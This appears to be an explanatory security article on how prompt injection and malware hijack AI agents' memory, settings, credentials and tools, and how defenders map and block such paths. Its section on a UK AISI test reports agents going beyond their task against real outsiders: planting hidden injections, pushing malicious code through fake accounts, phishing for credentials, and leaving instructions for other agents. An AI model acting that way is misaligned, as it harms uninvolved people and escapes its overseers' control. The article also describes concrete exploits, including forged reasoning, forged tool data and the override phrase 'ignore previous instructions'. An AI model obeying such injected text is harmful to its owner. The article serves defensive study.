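# Malware that takes control of AI agents, and how to protect their core components

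## What an AI agent is made of, and what it means to take control of one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that the text it produces leads to actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. Malware is software written to act against the person whose machine runs it. Now that people give agents access to their files and accounts, malware can tamper with an agent on the same machine. A malicious paragraph in an email can also do some of what malware does, if an agent reads it and follows its instructions.

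An attacker has taken control of an agent when the attacker, rather than the owner, decides what it does, whether for one action or for months. The harm depends largely on which part of the system the attacker has reached, so this section starts with the parts.

### One request, from start to finish

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a request through Codex CLI, the coding agent that Bolin and his colleagues at OpenAI build. In the example, a user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

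A program around the model, called the harness, always puts that sentence into a much longer input before the model receives it. In Claude Code, a rival agent made by Anthropic, the model is Claude. Anthropic's documentation lists the harness's jobs as accessing files, running commands, checking permissions, loading memory, and running the loop that links each action to the next.

In Codex, the input starts with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and a set of base instructions. The system message and base instructions together serve as what most people call the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever built the product. The next message describes the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, and explains when to ask the user for permission. The user's standing instructions follow. Many of these are stored in instruction files,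 which are plain text files with names like AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that a coding agent reads as orders for a project. The harness then adds a note on the current folder, followed by the request about the diagram. The context window is all the text the model reads before its next output.

Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant, but no mechanism forces the model to follow this order.

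The harness sends all this to a server that holds the weights, the numbers that training produced. Serving software on that machine loads the weights, runs the model, and returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, the request is for a shell command that prints the README. The model doesn't run tools itself, so the harness runs the command on the host (here the user's own computer), appends the output to the earlier input as text, and sends everything back to the server. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds.

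Codex resends the conversation with every request because its requests are stateless, meaning the server does not rely on a stored copy. If the README contains a malicious sentence, the model therefore receives that sentence again with every later call in the conversation. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items meant to preserve what happened, and an injected instruction could plausibly survive that too.

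Codex also reads settings from a file in the user's home directory, which can specify different base instructions, add tools or change the address of the model server. Anyone who can edit this file can therefore change the agent's instructions or send its conversations to another server. Extra tools usually come from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

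An agent also has credentials, the keys and tokens the harness uses to authenticate to other services on the user's behalf, and memory, the notes the agent saves in one session and the harness loads in the next. Claude Code reads much of this from .claude directories, one in the project and another in the user's home directory. These hold instruction files, settings, automatic memory, hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at a given event, such as the start of a session) and skills (instructions for a particular task, sometimes with scripts). Keeping these files together makes them easier to change, both for the user and for an intruder with write access.

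### Code that a machine runs and text that a model obeys

The payload is the part of an attack that does the harm. It can be code, which takes effect when a machine executes it, or text, which takes effect when the model follows its instructions. A text payload is much less certain to work, because the model may refuse the instructions or follow only some of them.

Text payloads arrive through prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the agent's owner. The injection is indirect when the instructions are in outside content that the agent fetches. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve him for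 interview. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "agent hijacking" when indirect injection causes an agent to take a harmful action.

The term prompt injection became common in September 2022. Riley Goodside had shown that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could be asked to translate a sentence into French and would instead follow an order in the sentence. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term earlier, on 13 May 2022. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* describes the company's private report of the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May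 2022.

Database programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing instructions and data through separate channels, and Willison hoped for the same separation in language models. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current designs. In December 2025, David C came to much the same view, writing that models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data and that there may never be a complete fix.

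Code payloads exploit a more familiar weakness: installing or loading software can execute it. Package managers often run scripts during installation, and some model files, including those in Python's pickle format, can run code when a program opens them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes the underlying assumption as implicit trust that installed tools, packages and models are benign.

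*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) proposes the word "promptware" for text payloads that behave like malware. It defines promptware as malware that is triggered by a prompt and works through an application's language model. The prompt can be text, an image or a sound recording. The definition excludes conventional exploits, such as memory corruption in the software around the model, even where the outcome is similar. The paper also divides promptware attacks into seven stages, from first entry to final harm. The definition is useful, but a defender who relied on it alone would overlook conventional exploits, which matter because each kind of payload can produce the other.

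An agent that obeys planted text can end up running an attacker's program. In one test, NIST staff gave an agent command-line access to a container that stood in for the user's computer, and planted instructions to download and run a program from an untrusted address. The agent frequently complied, but it used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, so the result is too old to show how easily current models fall for this. Also in October 2024, Willison relates, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got an Anthropic agent that operates a desktop computer to download and launch a file by showing it a web page that asked it to. Once such a program runs, the attacker has ordinary code on an ordinary machine, and Brodt and colleagues note that this may begin a second, conventional attack that no longer needs the model.

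The reverse can also happen. A program that can write to the user's files can add two sentences to an instruction file or a memory note, then delete itself. A scan for malicious programs would then find nothing, but the agent would still read the two sentences at the start of its next session.

### How much control, and for how long

In the smallest takeover, the attacker controls a single action. For example, an agent reads an email that orders it to forward a file to a stranger, does so, and returns to its owner's task. Even one action can be expensive. In November 2024, someone persuaded an agent called Freysa, which controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to transfer about $47,000, according to Brodt and colleagues. NIST measured this degree of control in its tests, counting an agent as hijacked if it completed the attacker's task once. Such a success rate doesn't show how long an attacker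 could have kept control.

The next level is control of a whole session. Because the harness resends the conversation to the model at each step, one injected instruction can influence everything the agent does until the user closes the session. If the agent saved nothing elsewhere, closing the session ends the attacker's control.

Persistence means that the attacker's control survives the end of a session or a restart. Malicious code has long been able to persist, typically by having the operating system start it at every boot. For malicious text, Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms of persistence. In the first, an instruction sits in a document, an email or a calendar entry and returns whenever the agent retrieves that item. In the second, the instruction sits in the agent's long-term memory, which the application adds to every later conversation whatever the user asks about. They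 consider the second form stronger. The first depends on the user raising a subject that leads the agent to retrieve the item.

Command and control gives the attacker a channel for sending new orders to the captured system, so they don't have to decide everything in advance. A demonstration against ChatGPT in October 2024 planted a memory that made it repeatedly fetch new instructions from a page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* presents a server that Rehberger had built for this purpose by March 2026. Captured agents check in with the server regularly and pick up tasks written in plain language. On OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, he relied on a file of routine chores that the agent rereads every 30 minutes by default.

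His control was patchy. One captured agent began to ignore the planted instructions after a while, some followed them only in part, and one identified them while summarising its notes for the day. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one researcher's remarks on his demonstrations and includes no counts, but it suggests that controlling an agent remotely through text is less reliable than controlling a computer remotely through code.

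Remote direction of this sort also seems rare so far, at least in public. Of the 36 studies and incidents that Brodt and colleagues tabulate, from February 2023 to January 2026, 17 involved some form of persistence and only two involved a command channel that worked through prompts. Most are researchers' demonstrations, and a list of published cases will tend to miss attacks that were kept secret. The degrees of control also don't always build on one another. Brodt and colleagues treat persistence as a precondition for command and control, yet in one of their two cases, the Reprompt attack on Microsoft Copilot, the hold depended on the session, not on memory.

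### Why the core components matter most

A core component is a part that, when altered, changes the system's behaviour in every later session or for every user. Most parts of an agent qualify, though they differ in how many sessions or users a change affects.

| Part | What it does | How far a compromise reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to any input | Everyone who uses that copy of the model |
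| Serving software | Loads the weights and runs the model | Everyone whose requests pass through that server |
| System prompt | Gives the product's standing instructions | Every session of the product |
| Instruction files | Give standing orders for a project or a user | Every session that loads them, including those of colleagues who copy the project |
| Memory | Carries notes from one session to the next | Later sessions of that user |
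| Settings | Fix permissions, hooks, tool servers and the model's address | Every later session under those settings |
| Tools | Carry out the actions the model requests | Every call to the altered tool |
| Credentials | Prove that the agent acts for its owner | Every account they open, with or without the agent, until the owner revokes them |
| Host | Runs the harness and stores its files | Everything the harness reads or runs there |

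A changed core component is usually worse than a single bad action because the owner can't put a limit on the damage. It can produce any number of bad actions, in sessions unrelated to the one in which the attacker got in. Restarting the agent doesn't help, since the harness loads the altered component again. If that component is the settings file, the change may remove the approval prompt that would have caught the next attack. A single bad action can still do more damage than a poisoned memory that is never used; the $47,000 went in one transfer.

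It is also harder to trace. Chu sorts attacks by the gap between planting the payload and the harm: within one call to the model, within a session, across sessions, or independent of sessions. In a cross-session attack, the attacker plants the payload through what looks like a normal write to memory, and the harm begins with a normal read, so no single session holds evidence of both. The last group includes payloads in the model's weights, where a trained-in trigger may stay inactive for thousands of sessions and leaves no trace in memory to audit.

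### What does not count as a takeover

An intruder who copies a company's chat logs or model weights has stolen something valuable but hasn't taken control of the agent, which still does what its owner wants. If a hidden instruction causes the agent itself to send out the logs, the attacker has controlled one of its actions, which is the smallest degree of takeover. Many of the cases in the table by Brodt and colleagues are of this kind. Stolen credentials are harder to classify because the theft alone doesn't change the agent, but the right key may let the thief edit its settings soon afterward.

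An agent can also do harm without an attacker. It may misread a request and delete the wrong folder, or its behaviour may shift slowly as it takes in biased material. Chu calls this shift drift and says it has no discrete payload. Security Boulevard's *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) reports that NIST, in a request for public comment on agent security, also listed hijacking, poisoning and misalignment as separate threats. The same limits on permissions help against all of them, but an investigation has to tell them apart. The log entry for a deleted folder looks the same in each case, so investigators must trace back from it to find out whether an outsider's text or program led to the command.

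## Tracing how a malicious payload could reach the core of a system

Before anything has gone wrong, a defender can trace the routes a payload could take, starting from whatever outsiders can write and ending at the components that govern later sessions. An investigator follows the same routes backward from the damage. For a small system, the defender can draw the routes on a sheet of paper. Security engineers use more elaborate versions called attack graphs.

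### Drawing the map

The first step is to list every source an outsider can write to. These sources include web pages and email, but the 36 attacks that Brodt and colleagues tabulate also got in through calendar invitations, public Slack messages, GitHub issues, Jira tickets, source code, a company's customer enquiry form and the end of a web address. Packages, skills and tool servers belong on the list too, because strangers write many of them.

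The second step is to list the core components, such as memory, settings and credentials. The third is to draw an arrow from one part to another wherever one can change the other or determine what it does. If the agent reads issues, there is an arrow from the issue comments to the context window. If it can save notes, there is another from the context window to memory. A core component is exposed if a path of arrows leads to it from an outside source.

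The arrows should show what each part can do, even if its designers didn't intend it. Some coding agents run a short list of supposedly safe commands, such as file searches, without asking the user. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts how Will Vandevanter, of the security firm Trail of Bits, showed in October 2025 that certain options make those commands run other programs. The agents checked the command's name but not its options. A diagram based on the agents' documentation would therefore have missed an arrow from the model to the host.

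Approval prompts and refusal training make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither removes an arrow from the diagram, because users approve things they shouldn't and models sometimes comply with malicious instructions. It's better to draw the arrow and estimate the attack's chance of success separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a coding agent reads issue comments and web pages, installs packages, and can write to its own memory and settings. Installing packages is its only way to run commands. The core components to protect are its memory and settings. A malicious payload could arrive in a comment, page or package and reach them through the context window or the host, where a package's installation script runs with the user's permissions.

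Comments and pages each have an arrow to the context window, and packages have one to the host. The context window has arrows to memory and settings because the agent can write to both, and to the host because the model may obey text telling it to install a package the attacker has published. The host also has arrows to memory and settings, because both are files that an installation script can edit.

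A malicious comment can reach memory in two ways. The agent can write a note to memory itself, or it can install a package whose script writes the note. A malicious web page can reach memory by the same two routes, and a tampered package that the agent would have installed anyway provides a fifth. The same five routes lead to the settings, which makes ten paths in total.

Removing the agent's permission to write to its settings eliminates two of the ten paths. Three of the remaining eight still lead to the settings, because an installation script edits the file directly, without needing that permission.

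| Permission removed | Paths to memory | Paths to settings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Writing to settings | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Installing packages | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Here, banning package installation blocks more paths than banning edits to the settings, even when counting only paths that lead to the settings. Blocking every path to the settings takes both bans, and even then, any comment or page the agent reads can still carry a payload into memory.

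The total number of paths is a poor measure of risk, since one easy, reliable path is worse than five difficult ones. The most important question is whether any path reaches a given component. The example also stops each path at the first core component it reaches, but in practice the path can continue. The harness loads a poisoned memory into the next session's context window, and the payload can then follow every arrow that leads out of that window.

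Researchers have demonstrated attacks along most of these arrows. SmarterArticles describes how Rein Daelman, of Aikido Security, submitted an issue with hidden instructions to the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An agent processing the issue ran shell commands that leaked the repository's access keys, including a GitHub token. Google patched the flaw within four days. A leaked token adds another arrow, because whoever holds it may be able to change the repository without going through the agent. In another test, Becca Lynch of NVIDIA used a pull request (a proposed code change) to add a malicious package to a project's list of dependencies. The coding agent Cursor, set to run commands without asking, installed the package and gave her a remote connection to the machine.

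These routes still work against newer models. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Mozilla's 0DIN team used a clean-looking repository to get Claude Code to run malicious commands. In July 2026, Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute published an exploit that ran an attacker's code through Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, the exploit worked with Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, among others.

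Defenders can't rely on public notices to learn of such routes. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws in their agents, then kept quiet about the flaws. Vulnerability scanners look for published vulnerabilities, so they won't warn people who still run the older versions.

### The seven stages of the promptware kill chain

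The map shows where a payload could go. Brodt and colleagues describe what a text payload does along the way as a kill chain, a term from conventional security for the sequence of steps from an intruder's first move to the final harm. The last column below shows how many of their 36 cases include each stage, according to their table.

| Stage | What happens | When an attack needs it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
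| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the context window | Always | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would normally refuse | Only if the model would refuse | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The payload uses the model to find out which tools, files and services it can reach | Optional; unnecessary if the attacker knows the target | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions survive the end of the session | Optional, except for command and control | 17 |
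| Command and control | The attacker sends new orders | Optional; depends on persistence and on an agent that fetches outside content | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | Optional | 11 |
| Action on objective | The harm occurs, such as theft of data or money | The purpose of the attack | 36 |

Promptware performs reconnaissance after it enters a system, rather than before as in an ordinary intrusion, using the information available to the model. An attacker can therefore plant text on a web page without knowing which application will read it, and the payload can use the model to identify what that application can do.

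Brodt and colleagues say that attackers may skip, merge or reorder the stages. One of their examples is *Invitation Is All You Need*, a 2025 demonstration against Google's assistant. The researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, which stayed in the user's calendar until the user asked about upcoming meetings. A delayed trigger got the instructions past the assistant's safeguards, and the assistant then opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. The attack covered five stages, without reconnaissance or a command channel.

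Some attacks skip stages, so a defense that blocks only one middle stage will miss the attacks that skip it. Blocking command and control would have stopped at most two of the 36 attacks. Preventing persistence would have interfered with 17, though some of those could still have done their damage in a single session.

### What the 36 cases show

The paper's abstract says that at least 21 attacks crossed four or more stages, but its introduction says at least 15. The table lists 22, of which 13 reached four stages and nine reached five. The introduction may count only the attacks from 2025 and January 2026, since 15 is the correct figure for that period.

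Brodt and colleagues describe a steady rise in the number of stages attacks reach. None of their three cases from 2023 went beyond three stages, while seven of twelve (58%) in 2024 and 15 of 21 (71%) in the last period reached at least four. Most of the rise came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figure rests on only three cases. The later increase would disappear if three attacks were coded differently. No case has gone beyond the five stages that Morris II, an experimental email worm, reached in March 2024.

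Seven of the 21 most recent cases involved coding assistants, which appear in none of the earlier cases. These assistants run commands and often hold credentials, so a successful injection can do more harm than one against a chatbot.

Some of the stage counts depend on generous definitions. Nine of the 17 cases of persistence required the application to retrieve a poisoned item. A malicious email, for example, counts as persistent simply because people keep their email. Without those nine, the number of attacks with four or more stages falls from 22 to 17. Only six attacks planted something that the application loads every time, and those most clearly reached a core component.

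The selection of cases is a bigger problem. The paper's authors chose and coded the cases themselves, and describe the set only as "prominent". Their reference list credits twelve of the 36 to one person, Johann Rehberger. Another three are earlier work by Nassi, one of the paper's authors, and all three are among the nine that reached five stages. Researchers also have a reason to add stages that a thief may not need to get the money, since a demonstration that spreads or persists is more interesting.

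The Freysa theft, which succeeded on the 482nd attempt, is one of the few cases where the paper reports a real loss. The table is good evidence that these attacks can work against products people use, but with so few real losses, it can't show how often anyone tries them.

### Who attacks in practice

Three security teams published measurements in 2026, and each counted something different. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious instructions on websites that its systems had scanned. *Fooling AI Agents*, which it published in March, lists 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing these instructions. One page carried 24 injection attempts, all meant to persuade an AI reviewer to approve an advertisement for fake military glasses. Other pages told agents to recommend a fraudulent betting site, buy a subscription or delete a database.

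Unit 42 rated the severity of these attacks by the attacker's intent because it had little information about which ones worked. An instruction to delete a database is therefore rated "critical" even if no agent has ever obeyed it. The company knew of no confirmed case of the advertising trick fooling a deployed reviewer. It also sells products that detect such attacks, so it benefits if the threat looks serious.

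Google searched a far larger collection, an archive of two to three billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The archive covers static sites such as blogs and forums but not social media. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, most of the injections Google reported were pranks, simple experiments or attempts to influence search results. A smaller number tried to steal data or destroy files. Malicious detections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this is not the share of web pages that carry an attack.

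Check Point, another security company, counted prompts rather than pages. SmarterArticles reports that Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. Of the three figures, this is the closest to a rate that an agent's owner could use. But it depends on whose prompts Check Point sees and how often its detector is wrong, and a detected injection may not have succeeded.

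Prompt injection attempts often fail. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested how models respond to instructions found on real web pages. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and less often when the input kept the page's structure. Even a success rate of a few percent could be worthwhile for an attacker, because one page can reach every agent that visits it.

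Many of the people writing these instructions aren't trying to take over anything. Unit 42 mentions job applicants who tell a screening model to hire them, academics who want kind reviews, and site owners who don't want AI systems copying their pages. Khodayari sees the practice partly as a conflict between websites and the automated systems that read them. Scammers mostly want a purchase or a recommendation. None of the web pages described above tried to plant lasting instructions in an agent's memory, although SmarterArticles says attackers have begun planting malicious configuration files that agents load across sessions.

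All of these surveys probably undercount the more careful attacks. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* found its cases by searching for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which a competent attacker would avoid. Google's static pages wouldn't include text that a script assembles after the page loads, a technique Unit 42 found attackers using. A scan of the public web also doesn't cover private emails, calendar invitations or a company's issue tracker. Crude attacks are clearly common and targeted ones appear rare, but the evidence that targeted attacks are rare is much weaker.

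### When the attacker was also an agent

In July 2026, an AI agent planted hidden instructions for another agent without any person asking it to, during a test conducted by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff conducted 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, instructing the agents to break in and find protected data. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

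In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the simulation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By subtraction, nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions. This rate is unreliable even for this test, because some agents picked up accounts and files left behind by earlier ones.

The most serious sequence began with a mistake. One agent found that a real programmer's email address used a domain it had already seen inside the test environment, SC Media (2026) reports. It concluded that infecting the programmer's open-source projects would give it control of its target. The agent then tried several routes to the same end:

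- It submitted a pull request containing malicious code to one project, and used a second fake account to argue for accepting it.
- It opened an issue on another project with a hidden prompt injection meant for the programmer's own Claude Code agent.
- It sent emails with malicious downloads, hoping to get the GitHub credentials it needed to approve the change itself.

A defender would include paths like these on the map, where an attack goes through a person, a coding agent that reads issues, or stolen credentials. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, ran the submitted code in a sandbox and warned the programmer, who rejected it. Demir also found the issue with the hidden instructions. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

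The conditions were unusual because filters were missing and a setup error gave some agents the wrong prompt, which led them to treat the task as impossible by the intended route. AISI says the error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents with the right prompt acted the same way. It also can't yet tell how far the agents treated the targets as real. The incident therefore gives little idea of how often agents would do this in ordinary use, but it shows that a capable model can find and try several of these routes in a few days without a human attacker directing it.

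AISI isolated its test machines from its other systems, but the machines could all read from and write to GitHub. One agent left public messages there offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

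## Limiting what outside text can make an agent do

Most agents are only useful if they read email, issues or web pages that other people wrote, so a defender can't keep all outside text out of the context window. But a defender can limit what that text makes the agent do by training the model to resist injected instructions, screening text before the model reads it, or designing the system so that outside text never determines which action the agent takes.

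An attack may need very little. The web page that led Anthropic's computer-use agent to run malware in October 2024 simply asked it to.

### Why injected text works

A model receives messages as a single stream of text, with markers that show each message's role. Developers train models to give text marked as tool output less authority than the user's words. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models track these markers internally.

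They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded each passage. Because the passages were identical across markers, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers.

Next they ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On the model's reasoning, the probe gave the "reasoning" role an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% with every marker removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. The model seems to identify its own reasoning by its style, regardless of the markers.

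The same thing happened with text written the way users write. Across four open models and 200 real conversations, such text scored between 76% and 88% as user text even when the researchers marked it as tool output. Ye and colleagues call this effect role confusion. It matters for injected commands because they usually sound like a user but arrive through a tool.

They also built an attack to exploit it. A helper model writes a passage that imitates the target's private reasoning and concludes that a forbidden request is acceptable. The attacker then adds this passage to a message or a web page. In one test, agents with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page. An ordinary hidden command got them to upload the file in at most 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model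 tested.

In a chat version of the attack, forged reasoning with absurd justifications, such as the user wearing a green shirt, worked 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. When the researchers reworded the forged reasoning to keep the argument but remove the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This is their best evidence that the style makes the attack work, because the content stayed nearly the same.

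The probe also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues put the same command inside 212 framings, some of which simply claimed that the text came from the user, and made 1,000 attempts on an agent. When they grouped the attempts by how strongly the probe scored the command as user text, 2% succeeded in the lowest-scoring group and 70% in the highest.

The probes covered only four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the attacks targeted OpenAI models from 2025, so newer models may behave differently. Ye and colleagues also conclude that today's trained defences amount to memorised attack patterns. That is plausible, but their probes measure how a model represents a text's source, which is only indirect evidence about what makes it refuse.

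### Why it may never be fully fixed

These results support David C's argument, made for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. A language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given, and it processes instructions as part of that text.

He therefore prefers to compare prompt injection to the older "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its authority. He advises assuming that some injections will always succeed, limiting the consequences with ordinary software, and not using language models for jobs where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of the cause in *LLM agents security duality*, which lists "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to separate instructions from data, among six architectural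 weaknesses of agents.

The main objection is that this describes only current models, and a future one might reliably represent where a text came from. Ye and colleagues treat this as an open question and suggest using their probes to check whether a new training method achieves it. Defenders can't rely on a model that nobody has built yet, so David C's advice holds for now.

### Forged data instead of orders

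Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that contain no instructions to the agent. The attacker forges a fact that the agent relies on, and the agent does harm while carrying out its owner's request.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a GitHub issue. The tool that reads the issue returns each comment with its author's name and role. GitHub supplies those fields, so an attacker can't edit them, but the attacker can write anything in the body of their own comment, including text formatted to look like a second comment by the maintainer. The model then treats that text as a real comment from the maintainer and runs the command it contains.

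This worked against Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Choi and colleagues also got the same three agents to merge malicious code without reading it. The pull request's description imitated the record of an earlier tool call, so the agent behaved as if it had already fetched the code and found it harmless.

Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser, three agents that operate web browsers, had a similar flaw. These agents number the elements of a page, and a fake product review could include an imitation "Read More" button with the same number as the real "Buy Now" button. An agent trying to read more reviews would then buy the product. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

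Ordinary software would reject most of these forgeries, because the tool marks the attacker's punctuation as plain text. A model doesn't apply such strict rules. In tests on JSON, a common format for structured data, forgeries with the wrong punctuation worked nearly as often as those with the expected punctuation.

Filters miss the attack because they look for instructions, and a forged comment looks like ordinary data. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, caught 326 of 935 conventional injections and none of 108 forged-data attacks. Another checker, which compares the agent's actions with the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 and referred the other 14 to a person. Only one of those referrals identified the real problem. The actions did match the request, since the developer had asked for the maintainer's fix. Approval prompts are also weak because the agent's explanation to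 the user repeats the forged facts.

Against an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with no added defence, 0.2% of the conventional injections and 49.1% of the forged-data attacks succeeded. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the conventional attacks came from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks from 2024 that developers have had time to train against, while Choi and colleagues wrote the forged-data attacks themselves. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. Still, a low success rate for conventional injections doesn't mean that an agent is safe from forged-data attacks.

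A simple countermeasure is to make the format unpredictable. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser because Atlas gives page elements random identifiers, which an attacker can't guess. When Choi and colleagues added random suffixes to the field names in their agent test, the attack's success rate fell from 49.1% to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its normal tasks, compared with 86.5% before. Most of the attacks that still worked added a whole fake item to a list, such as a transaction that the agent then included in a total. Random names don't help with free-form text, which has no fields to rename.

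### Training the model to resist

Developers usually train a model to resist injections by attacking it themselves. An automated attacker writes injections, the developer keeps those that work, and further training rewards the model for finishing the user's task without following the injected instructions. A larger collection of successful attacks would presumably give a stronger defence.

In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a case where training a model on a larger set of attacks protected it less well against new ones than training on a smaller set. They ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282. They then retrained the model separately on each collection and tested both versions with three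 attacks that neither had seen. At worst, attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the version trained on PISmith's collection and on 11 against the version trained on RL-Hammer's.

The test was small and unusually hard. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. They repeated the comparison with another training method and another model, and the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. But outside the main result, the differences were only one or two tasks out of 40, and one favoured the larger collection. The study shows that more attacks don't guarantee a better defence, but it is only weak evidence that they usually make it worse.

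The proposed explanation is that the attack tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by rewording that trick for thousands of tasks. Both tools try to encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their tool satisfied its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

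He and colleagues' system, also called PIPETTE, rewards new methods instead. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and an algorithm reduces these descriptions to a dictionary of basic strategies. Each new injection then gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well the dictionary explains it. The attack tool earns a bonus only for injections that work. The bonus equals one minus the score, so a reworded old trick earns almost none.

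PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns. The agent practises checking, before it acts, whether the latest tool output contains an injected instruction meant to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. During training, the system also compares how likely the agent would be to produce each piece of its output if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it. Training can then reward the useful parts of a long attempt and discourage the harmful ones, instead of giving the whole attempt a single score.

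The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded before and after PIPETTE training. The static attacks used fixed text. The adaptive attack rewrote its injection after each failure, with up to 248 attempts per task.

| Model | Static, before | Static, after | Adaptive, before | Adaptive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 0.4% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% | 0.5% | 70% | 5% |
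| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 2.2% | 92.5% | 10% |

The adaptive figures again come from the 40 hard tasks, so 10% means four tasks. The same adaptive attack succeeded more often against earlier trained defences, at 12.5% for Meta-SecAlign on the Llama model and 30% for SecOPD on Qwen3.6-27B. The attacker was a small model with four billion parameters, and He and colleagues acknowledge that a larger attack budget might succeed more often.

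A model can resist injections by stopping work whenever it sees something odd, but this makes it less useful. Standard retraining on RL-Hammer's collection reduced the share of normal tasks that the Llama model completed from 40% to 15%. PIPETTE largely avoided this drop. After training, the Llama model completed 41% of normal tasks, and Qwen3.6-27B completed 93%, down from 94%. During adaptive attacks, however, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task 88% to 90% of the time, down from 97.5%.

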